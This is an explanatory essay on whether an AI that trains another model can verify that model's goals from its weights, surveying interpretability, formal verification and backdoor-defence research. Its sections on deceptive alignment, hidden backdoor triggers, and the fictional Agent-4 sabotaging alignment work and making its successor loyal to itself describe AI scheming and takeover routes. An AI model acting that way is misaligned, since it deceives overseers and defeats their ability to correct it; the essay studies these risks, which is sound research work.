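# Can an AI verify the goals of the models it trains by inspecting their weights?

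## What would it mean for one AI to verify another's goals?

In AI safety, goal verification is the task of finding out what a trained AI model's choices tend to bring about, reliably enough to trust the answer in situations where nobody has tested the model. AI companies face this task with every model they release. It also arises when one AI system, the *teacher*, trains another, the *student*, which is usually smaller or weaker. A teacher can hold a complete copy of its student and record every number the student computes. This access may or may not be enough to learn the student's goals. Companies have the same access to their own models today and cannot use it to certify those models' goals.

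### A network with four weights

Language models, like most AI systems now in wide use, are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numbers come from training instead of from a programmer.

Take a network whose only job is to decide whether to report a fault in a computer program. It receives two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the program has a fault and 0 if it has none. The second, x₂, is 1 if somebody will check the report and 0 if nobody will. The network computes

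h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

y = v × h

and an output y near 1 counts as a report, an output near 0 as silence. The four numbers w₁, w₂, b and v are the *weights*. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. The number h is an *activation*, a temporary value that the network computes for one particular input. A large language model consists of the same two kinds of number, except that it has billions of weights.

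Training adjusts the weights in small steps. Suppose they start at w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0, b = 0 and v = 1, and the first example is a faulty program whose report somebody will check, so both inputs and the right output are 1. The network produces 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25. The standard training procedure, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.05. The output rises to 0.84 and the error drops below 0.03. Real training repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

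*Fine-tuning* is more of the same, starting from weights that earlier training has already set. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe the usual sequence: developers first train a large model to predict data such as text, then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function learned from human judgements scores what the model does. *Distillation* trains a model to reproduce what another model produces, often so that a small, cheap model picks up much of the skill of an expensive one. (A model can also learn from a slowed-down version of itself, by training to reach in one step the conclusions it previously reached after long thought.)

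Someone with *black-box access* to the small network can only send it pairs of inputs and see what comes out. Someone with *white-box access* can read, copy, run and edit its weights and activations.

### The teacher's problem

A capable AI might make weaker models to do part of its work, such as a model cheap enough to run in thousands of copies or a specialist for one narrow job. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025 about an AI company named OpenBrain, includes a cheap model called Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than the company's best system, Agent-3, and ten times cheaper. If Agent-3 itself had made the smaller model, it would have had good reason to check whether thousands of copies would pursue the goals it intended.

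From here on, we assume that the teacher's interpretability methods, which explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it, are no better than those of 2026. Without this assumption the question would be much less interesting, because one can always imagine an AI clever enough to invent a method that settles it. The teacher may still apply existing methods faster, more often and more patiently than any human team could.

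The tools of 2026 fall well short of fully explaining how a large network works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long had the main aim of producing such an explanation by breaking networks into understandable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year, the team has moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe as a pivot away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Both teams still look inside models, and Lindsey's reasons for the change include a growing need to do so, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But an AI limited to these methods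 has no general procedure for translating the network it is training into a list of goals.

### Why the answer matters for AI takeover

Arguments about AI takeover often depend on what happens when a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those its developers intended, builds other AIs. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is misaligned and succeeds in making its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's written specification. Daniel Filan interviewed Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and raised the objection that if alignment is very hard for humans, it will probably be hard for AIs too. Lifland agreed that the two are somewhat correlated, but his main answer was that Agent-4 in the story puts perhaps a thousand times as much thinking, adjusted for quality, into aligning its successor as humans would have done. He also suggested,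 with less confidence, that an AI may have an easier target than humans do, because it only has to pass on goals that training has already produced once.

Salib (2024) takes the objection much further in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that most AIs able to build a more capable AI would have good reason to refuse, since the new system would threaten its maker as advanced AI threatens humans. Giving the new system the same goal doesn't remove the danger. If an AI's objective credits it only for the paper clips it makes itself, installing that objective in a stronger AI creates a rival for steel. In the interview, Filan raised the related difficulty that a goal such as staying in power refers to a different system once another model holds it. In the scenario, Agent-4 avoids this problem by giving Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

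Salib supposes that the first AI may be able to see its own final goal, as an objective function that humans programmed and that it could paste into another system. For present-day models, this seems to me the weakest step in the argument, or at least the one that transfers least well.

Training scores a neural network's outputs, but the resulting goals may not match the scoring rule. A teacher that copies the rule therefore does not necessarily copy the goal.

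Both arguments concern successors stronger than their makers. A weaker student is less of a threat on its own, but a misaligned teacher that depends on thousands of weaker models to write its code or watch its computers still has a problem if some of them would report it to humans or pursue their own goals. Being able to verify their goals would largely remove that obstacle to a takeover. The same ability would be just as useful to a well-aligned teacher whose job is to produce trustworthy models for people.

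### Three things a teacher might want to know

A teacher could ask how its student behaves on tested inputs, how it will behave on untested inputs, or what inside the student produces the behaviour. Two finished versions of the fault-reporting network show how much the answers can differ. Network A has the weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1, b = −1, v = 1. Network B has w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, b = 0, v = 1. Training and testing covered only cases in which somebody checked the report.

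| Fault in the program? | Report checked? | Tested? | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 0 | 1 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B give the same output on every tested input, but A reports faults only when somebody will check, while B reports them regardless. More training of the same kind would not separate them. Since x₂ is always 1 in the training cases, w₂ and b affect the output only through their sum, and gradient descent moves both by the same amount at every step. Training therefore never changes the difference between w₂ and b. If the other starting weights are kept as before, the starting values of w₂ and b determine which behavior the network ends up with. Starting from w₂ = 0 and b = 0 produces a network that behaves like B, and starting from w₂ = 1 and b = −1 produces one that behaves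 like A.

With four weights, anyone can see that the cause is A's large w₂, which B lacks. The structure of large networks prevents people from reading a language model's weights this way.

Larger models add a complication, because a model that can plan may behave well in order to earn high reward. Ngo and colleagues use the established term deceptive alignment for a model that does this mainly as a means to some other end. In their example, a model in training prefers one action, but the reward favours another. If the model considers only the immediate result, it takes the action it prefers, loses reward, and training changes it. If it plans further ahead, it takes the rewarded action until training ends, which preserves its preference, and then acts on that preference. Its training record could look identical to that of a second model that takes the rewarded action throughout because it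 favours that outcome.

The gap can arise without deception. Ngo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) in which agents were rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key worked well. When the experimenters supplied more keys than boxes, the agents still collected keys competently, even though most of the keys were now useless. Their behaviour in training had fitted the goals "open boxes" and "collect keys" equally well.

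A model's *goal*, then, is what its choices consistently tend to bring about across situations, including ones it was never tested in. Ngo and colleagues define a narrower notion, the internally represented goal, which a model has if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The little network makes no such predictions, so it has no goal in their sense. They also allow for a model with several goals, some aligned and some not, which interact in complicated ways. There may therefore be no single sentence that states a student's goal for its teacher to find.

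Even knowing which goals cause a model's behavior doesn't tell us how it will act in every untested case. Ngo and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to value both honesty and making money. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for profitable strategies will probably turn up some that are honest by the model's standard but not by ours. An AI training this model could correctly find that it values honesty for its own sake and still mispredict its behavior.

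### Having the numbers and knowing the motive

People in the AI industry, including a handful of company leaders, have argued that an AI could not deceive its developers because they have full access to its "brain". *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports this argument and replies that the thoughts are hard to read. The disagreement depends on what "access" means. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes having a model's weights from understanding how the model thinks and decides. A developer can have access to all of the parameters, known as white-box access, and still have to treat the model as opaque. Whoever trains the model would need to interpret it to gain direct knowledge of its motivations, which is sometimes called read access.

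Carlsmith cares about the distinction because of a problem he calls generalization without room for mistakes. Some inputs are safe to test, but others would give an AI a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm, and the only direct way to test its behaviour on those is to expose it to one. Developers must therefore infer how it will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones, with no second attempt if they are wrong. Knowing the AI's motivation directly would make the inference much easier.

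Inspecting the weights may not be necessary, though. Carlsmith observes that he can be quite confident his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance and nobody has read the friend's brain. Most trust between people rests on behaviour, and developers can study an AI's behaviour far more intensively than anyone can study a person's. They can run a model on a vast range of safe inputs, change one detail at a time, and watch how its behaviour changes during training. But Carlsmith thinks purely behavioural methods may struggle to rule out a student that behaves well strategically, if it is advanced enough and aware enough of its situation. A student weaker than its teacher may be worse at pretending, which is one reason to consider AI teachers separately from human ones.

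### Evidence, verification and certification

An observation is *evidence* for a claim about a student's goals if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. By this standard, a perfect score on the checked programs is no evidence that the teacher has network B rather than network A, because either network would always get one. *AI 2027* describes the same problem on a larger scale. As honesty training proceeds, Agent-3 fabricates results less often, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying. The company's attempt to verify Agent-3's alignment is inconclusive because the model's behaviour fits several hypotheses.

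Later in the scenario, the evidence gets stronger. Agent-4 performs better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests it had been putting effort into sabotage. Probes (detectors trained on a model's internal activity) also flag apparent thoughts of deception and takeover where those subjects are irrelevant. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and the company's leaders can still call the evidence circumstantial. The scenario is fictional and proves nothing about real probes, but it illustrates the difference between having evidence about a model's goals and verifying them. To *verify* a claim about a student's goals is to establish it with enough confidence to rely on it in situations that can't be tested. How much confidence is enough depends on what the student will be able to do.

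*Certifying* a model's goals is harder still, because it means verifying them to a standard that others can check, with only a small, stated chance of error, such as one in a thousand. A teacher that watched its student's entire training might be justifiably sure of the student's goals but unable to show a third party why.

Certifying the four-weight network is trivial because it has only four possible inputs, and anybody can run them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs that are ten pieces long, and real inputs can be many thousands of pieces long, so checking them one by one is infeasible. A mathematical proof about the network would make checking every input unnecessary, but Ngo and colleagues point out that present neural networks are effectively black boxes, so nobody can formally verify that they will reliably behave as intended.

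## If every weight is visible, why are the goals not?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who work on machine learning, have argued that full access to an AI's weights gives its developers far more control over it than anyone has over another person. Belrose published the core of the argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* in 2023, and she and Pope extended it later that year in *AI is easy to control*. She points out that parents have only example, reward and punishment to work with, yet most children turn out reasonably well. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but scanners pick up only coarse traces of their activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. A neural network, by contrast, is a computer program that its developers can easily read, copy and rewrite.

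A teacher seems to be in an even better position. The student's weights determine what it computes for every input, including how it would act in situations nobody has thought of yet, so any goal it has must be encoded in them. (Most language models choose each word partly at random, but the weights fix the odds.) The teacher can also run the same copy a thousand times on the same input and edit a different activation each time. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes Pope and Belrose's argument that such experiments go far beyond those in psychology because developers can reset the AI's memory between runs, so every experiment is perfectly repeatable and the AI can't adapt to the last one.

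Belrose's main argument is about gradient descent. Because its calculation uses everything the network computes, she thinks it is almost impossible to trick. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, she argues, the plan would not help it earn good feedback. Gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, so training would almost surely make the plan less likely.

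This argument is about changing a network, whereas verification means finding out what the changes have produced. In the discussion below Byrnes's post, Belrose says that her case holds wherever developers align an AI with white-box optimisation, and optimisation doesn't require anyone to understand the result. For example, Network A reports faults only when somebody will check, but its error on the tested inputs is zero, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

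Belrose's point about simplicity has force here. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The training examples never change the difference between w₂ and b, so the decay would gradually remove it, and A would come to behave almost exactly like B. With a large model, it is much less clear which goal is simpler. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks, commenting on the same post, imagines a model that knows a thumbs-up button determines its reward. Throughout training, "the human is happy" and "somebody pressed the button" are either both true or both false. Marks thinks both are about equally simple for an AI that knows enough about the world, and doesn't find it obvious which one the model would come to value.

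Pope and Belrose also expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next, indefinitely. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied in the same discussion that this works if each generation can ensure that the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense. He said it doesn't clearly work if the older AIs can only monitor the newer ones closely enough to use them safely, because the newer ones might all be waiting to misbehave on tasks too hard to oversee. The plan therefore requires each generation to get the next one's goals right, and gradient descent gives the older AIs no separate way to check whether they have.

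Byrnes, like Carlsmith, separates access from understanding, and he gives an idea of how wide the gap may be. If a language model reliably answers "apple" and somebody asks why it didn't answer "banana", a satisfying explanation might take decades of work. The programmers of the Linux kernel can often explain their program's behaviour within minutes. (One commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought that less than a decade of research might be enough for language models.)

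### Three concepts in two numbers

The kernel's programmers named its variables and gave most of them one job each. In the fault-reporting network, x₂ means "somebody will check" only because a person set it up that way. When a large model is trained, nobody assigns meanings to its numbers, and a single number usually helps represent many concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

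Suppose a student has only two activations, which can be positive or negative, and has to keep track of three concepts: the program has a fault, somebody will check, and the deadline is close. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

fault = (1, 0)

check = (−0.5, 0.87)

deadline = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several concepts are present, the network adds their directions. To recover a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that concept's direction, adds the results, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative.

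| Concepts present | Activations | Reading for fault | Reading for check | Reading for deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fault | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| check | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| deadline | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| fault and check | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, it comes through perfectly. Two come through at half strength, and all three cancel out, as if none were present. The arrangement therefore works well for concepts that rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in ordinary text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes toy networks that could store more concepts as the concepts became rarer.

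An inspector can't watch a single "check" neuron, because a first activation of −0.5 could mean that somebody will check or that the deadline is close. Even knowing both activations isn't quite enough, because adding the same amount of all three concepts leaves both activations unchanged. The inspector can work out which concepts are present only by assuming that few are present at once. Sparse autoencoders, which automatically search for the directions that represent concepts, build in that assumption.

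A larger student won't necessarily be easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues argue that arbitrarily large models can still have much of their content in superposition, and note that language models presumably know of more little-known people than they have neurons. They also suggest that researchers might one day be able to say that none of a model's features for deceptive behaviour take part in certain circuits. That assurance would be valuable to a teacher checking its student, but it would require a complete list of those features, so a tool that found only most of them would not be enough.

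### Many explanations of one network

Even a complete dictionary of the student's concepts would not show how the student uses them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that many behaviours come from structured interactions between components in different layers. Researchers try to capture these interactions as *circuits*, parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. A teacher might hope to find the circuit responsible for its student's goal and identify the goal from it.

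There may be no single circuit that produces a given behaviour. Suppose network A had a second hidden unit identical to its first, and any output above 0.5 counted as a report. Either unit alone would then produce A's behaviour, so either could be deleted without changing that behaviour.

Training produces this sort of redundancy even when nobody intends it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates (AND, OR and so on) to its neurons, giving more than 45,000 explanations of the network in total. When they widened the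 hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the count, up to a point.

Méloux and colleagues stress that these are toy networks, but real language models have the problem too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a standard task in which it has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They found one circuit, then searched for a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96 of them, and each did the task perfectly with the rest of the network switched off. Their mathematical analysis attributes the existence of multiple circuits to superposition.

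How much this matters to a teacher depends on whether different circuits perform different computations. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason to think they often don't. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using words of different rarity, and the circuits looked specialised for rare or common words. But connections found with one kind of word also worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that used two mechanisms. So a teacher that finds two very different circuits may have two partial descriptions of the same computation.

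An AI that had identified a model's circuits would still have to know whether its description holds for inputs other than those used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task can work badly on another, which suggests that a model may handle examples of the same task in different ways. Changing the level of detail doesn't obviously help. Across five models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons varied from one example to the next.

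A natural check is to delete the suspect neurons and see whether the behaviour goes away, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how this can mislead. Setting twelve chosen neurons to zero in a small model cut its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But the answers barely changed when Yavuz gave the same twelve neurons the values they take on *other* capital questions. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign of any information about the particular question, although the deletion alone suggested that they stored knowledge of capitals. In a second experiment, on riddles that take two steps of reasoning, overwriting twelve neurons changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those the group contained two separate subsets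 that would each have been enough to change it. So if a student model stops misbehaving after its teacher deletes some neurons, that does not show where the student's goal was.

Researchers can instead start with a candidate algorithm and look for a translation between its steps and the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. An AI inspecting a model it trained could then "find" whatever goal it was looking for. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, but that assumes networks store information linearly, which has to be justified.

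These experiments dealt with copying, logic gates and film trivia, where the right answer is known, and none of them looked for goals. Goals are more diffuse, so they are probably no easier to identify.

### Every possible prompt

Suppose the teacher gives up on explanation and simply wants to know that the student never does a certain thing. Running every input is as hopeless here as it was for certification. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, or word-pieces, the number of prompts exactly 100 tokens long is

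50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 7.9 × 10⁴⁶⁹.

Nearly all possible 100-token prompts are gibberish, but excluding those would still leave too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ prompts would remain. Random testing is also unlikely to find rare exceptions. If the student misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular ten-token phrase, a random 100-token prompt has about a 10⁻⁴⁵ chance of including it.

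White-box access can avoid this problem because algebra can cover a whole range of inputs at once. To prove or refute the claim "if the program has a fault, the output is at least 0.5", we set x₁ = 1 and let x₂ be any number from 0 to 1. In network B, the hidden unit and the output then always equal 1, which proves the claim. In network A, the output equals x₂, so the claim fails whenever x₂ is below 0.5. This reveals A's flaw without anyone having to guess that checking was the input to vary.

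It was easy because there was only one hidden unit. Each hidden unit computes max(0, z), a function known as a ReLU, which is either on or off. While every unit stays in one state, the whole network is linear, and linear problems are easy. But each extra unit can double the number of on-off combinations, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, and 300 units allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a method that always found one quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which decades of work have produced none.

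Worst-case hardness concerns all ReLU networks, including the most awkward ones anybody could construct, and a network that came out of ordinary training may be nothing like those. Katz and colleagues expected their own algorithm to do badly in the worst case, but still used it to prove properties of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. The algorithm first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring whether each ReLU is on or off, and splits into cases only when necessary. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which builds on the method, reports that splitting is often unnecessary. Hardness is also not limited to neural networks. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) proves that some simple questions about decision trees, which people usually regard as interpretable, are just as intractable in the worst case.

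The theorem does rule out a fast procedure that works for every student, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. Where each added unit doubles the number of cases, a thousand times more computing power lets an AI teacher handle only about ten more units. We can also infer little about language models from success with 300 units, since even GPT-2 has tens of thousands of comparable ones.

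Verifying goals faces a more basic obstacle than computing time. The aircraft researchers could write their properties as simple inequalities between a network's input and output numbers. Nobody knows how to write "pursues the goals its teacher intended" that way. A teacher could prove that its student never outputs a particular word, but harmful behaviour can't be defined by a fixed list of words.

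### Proofs that use explanations

Explanation and proof can help each other. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny networks, built like language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences, so running a network on all of them can prove how accurate it is. The researchers also worked out that each network pays much more attention to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. They used this explanation to write shorter proofs.

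| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its three paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of how the paths work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is not quite complete, and the proof has to assume that any missing part reduces accuracy as much as possible.

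Assuming the worst case makes the method attractive for certification. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a checking program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A bad explanation gives a weak bound but never a false one, so a third party wouldn't have to trust the AI that produced the explanation. The explanation also doesn't have to be unique, so if 45,000 explanations fit a network, any one that gives a strong bound will do.

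Proofs about a network are hard to scale because unexplained errors in one layer feed into the next. Unless a proof shows that these errors cancel, its bound must allow for them adding up. If each layer could double the error it receives and contribute 0.01 of its own, the bound after twenty layers would exceed 10,000, even if the real error were tiny. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such proofs automatically, using a tool that describes all of a network's layers with one set of concepts. In a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers, but its bounds for the whole model still ruled nothing out.

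Researchers often read a simplified stand-in for part of a model instead of the model itself. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) pursue the more modest target of proving how far the two can differ when somebody replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. Retraining one stand-in for GPT-2 with verification in mind cut the largest possible difference by about 90%. But only two or three of the twenty concepts most active for a sentence were guaranteed to stay in the top twenty after rewording. This is partly because the model itself is sensitive to wording, since swapping a single word changed its next-word prediction for 21% of sentences. Their verifier doesn't yet scale to a full language model, so they treat each layer separately.

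Gross and colleagues also bounded only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy on 17 million sequences leaves nearly 800,000 on which the network could output anything. That may be acceptable for finding the largest of four numbers. But a student that acts against its teacher once in a billion prompts would satisfy almost any guarantee of this kind, and ruling it out would take a proof about the worst case instead of the average.

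### Behaviour planted on purpose

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has studied such rare exceptions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on one special input, the trigger, and the same on almost all others. The defender receives the altered function and an input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. The defender has a chance of succeeding because the trigger is chosen at random, not by the attacker.

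How hard defence is depends on the kinds of function involved and on how much computation the defender has. With unlimited computation, defence is exactly as hard as learning, which means working out an unknown function of the same kind from examples of its inputs and outputs. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier than learning, because a defender can efficiently protect some kinds of function that nobody can efficiently learn. Under the same limits, defence becomes impossible once the functions are rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. More generally, cryptographic results show that there are planted behaviours nobody can find efficiently, even with a model's full weights.

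Even a win for the defender falls short of verification, because the defender only has to recognise a trigger when one arrives, while verification requires knowing beforehand that no trigger exists. But the impossibility result assumes an opponent who can make the altered function as hard to understand as possible. Gradient descent doesn't deliberately obscure the function, so a student that has picked up an unwanted goal by accident may be much easier to inspect than these theorems suggest. A teacher can't count on that if it starts from weights somebody else supplied.

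## What can current tools read from a model's activations?

Nobody can prove what a language model will do on every possible input, so researchers run it on particular inputs and try to interpret its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. Most tools in use in 2026 take the list for one token after one layer and turn it into a score, a set of concepts or a paragraph of English.

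### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a concept, such as "somebody will check this report", and collects inputs labelled yes or no. The researcher then runs the model on them and fits a formula that predicts the label from the activations:

p = σ(u · h + c)

In this formula, h is the list of activations and u is a list of the same length. The product u · h means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total into a probability. Fitting sets u and c without changing the model. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this "the dumbest possible technique". In its example, a model has three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the model processes text about cats, so the line from zero to that point is the cat direction.

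The student in the earlier example packs three concepts into two activations, with fault at (1, 0), check at (−0.5, 0.87) and deadline at (−0.5, −0.87). A probe for "check" might have u = (−5, 8.7) and c = −5. It gives 0.99 when only "check" is present, and almost 0 when only "fault" or only "deadline" is. But if the program has a fault and somebody will check, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the probe gives about 0.5. Somebody who fitted the probe on one concept at a time wouldn't see this failure. Adding mixed examples and refitting would fix it here, but a teacher can't collect examples of every situation its student will meet.

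A probe can show that the activations contain information about checking, but not that the model uses it. Labels are also harder to get for goals. Programs with and without faults are easy to collect, but to fit a probe for "the student is working against its teacher", the teacher would need examples where it already knew this was happening.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only the concept that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for concepts without labels, by approximating each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

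h ≈ d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d are the same for every input. The strengths f depend on the input and are never negative. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the rule that computes the strengths, to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where ĥ is the weighted sum. The squared distance keeps the approximation close, and the penalty λ pushes most of the strengths to zero.

Suppose the dictionary already contains the student's three directions and the activations are (0.5, 0.87). One unit each of "fault" and "check" produces these activations, with a penalty of 2λ. Three units of "fault", three of "check" and two of "deadline" produce the same activations, but with a penalty of 8λ, so the SAE uses the shorter description. The shorter description is usually right, but when all three concepts are present in equal amounts, they cancel out and the SAE lists none of them.

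The directions in the dictionary come without labels. A person or a language model has to label each one by reading the texts for which it is strongest, and the label can be misleading. According to *God Help Us*, a direction that researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams' dictionaries for the same model also disagreed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that SAEs can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. A dictionary might therefore miss an unwanted goal that rarely comes up in the training text.

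In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether detectors built on SAE concepts cope better with unfamiliar inputs than ordinary probes, as researchers had hoped. The task was to spot harmful intent in users' prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which were very effective and needed little compute, and that the team was giving SAE research lower priority as a result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines other possible uses, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. Simple methods did about as well as SAEs, which had seemed promising at first. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers suggest that a lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to whether an SAE will be useful for anything else.

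SAEs are still useful for finding things researchers weren't looking for. In the "pragmatic vision" that DeepMind's team published in December 2025, Smith and colleagues credit SAEs with the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. The team thinks that once researchers know what they want to study, building a dataset for it works better.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire took a more optimistic view, arguing that most neurons have one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks this neuron, which researchers had taken for an arbitrary mixture, detects pointy things, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of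 the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. *I Can See Everything* quotes his preliminary estimate of roughly 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, but cautions that this figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7%.

If Cammarata is right, a teacher could read many of its student's neurons directly, and superposition would be less of an obstacle than it seemed. The teacher would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee they have understood a model completely. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world only when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

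### Readings in words

In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words from the model's own vocabulary. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each of a network's earlier numbers would change each of its later numbers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages these tables over many positions in text to produce one fixed linear map for each layer. Some positions add only noise, so their improved J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a table for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate results that the model used in its reasoning more reliably than the original.

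The lens needs no labels, and once its maps have been computed, running it takes little more compute than running a probe. But it produces a list of words without showing how they relate. If "check" and "report" both appear, the student might be about to report the fault because somebody will check, or it might have detected the check but be about to report the fault whether or not anybody checks.

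An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes an activation and a question about it, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and writes an answer. Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they know from the text that produced them. For example, they take an activation from a conversation in which a user has asked for paradoxes about quantum mechanics, then train the oracle to describe how the assistant engages the user, using only the activation.

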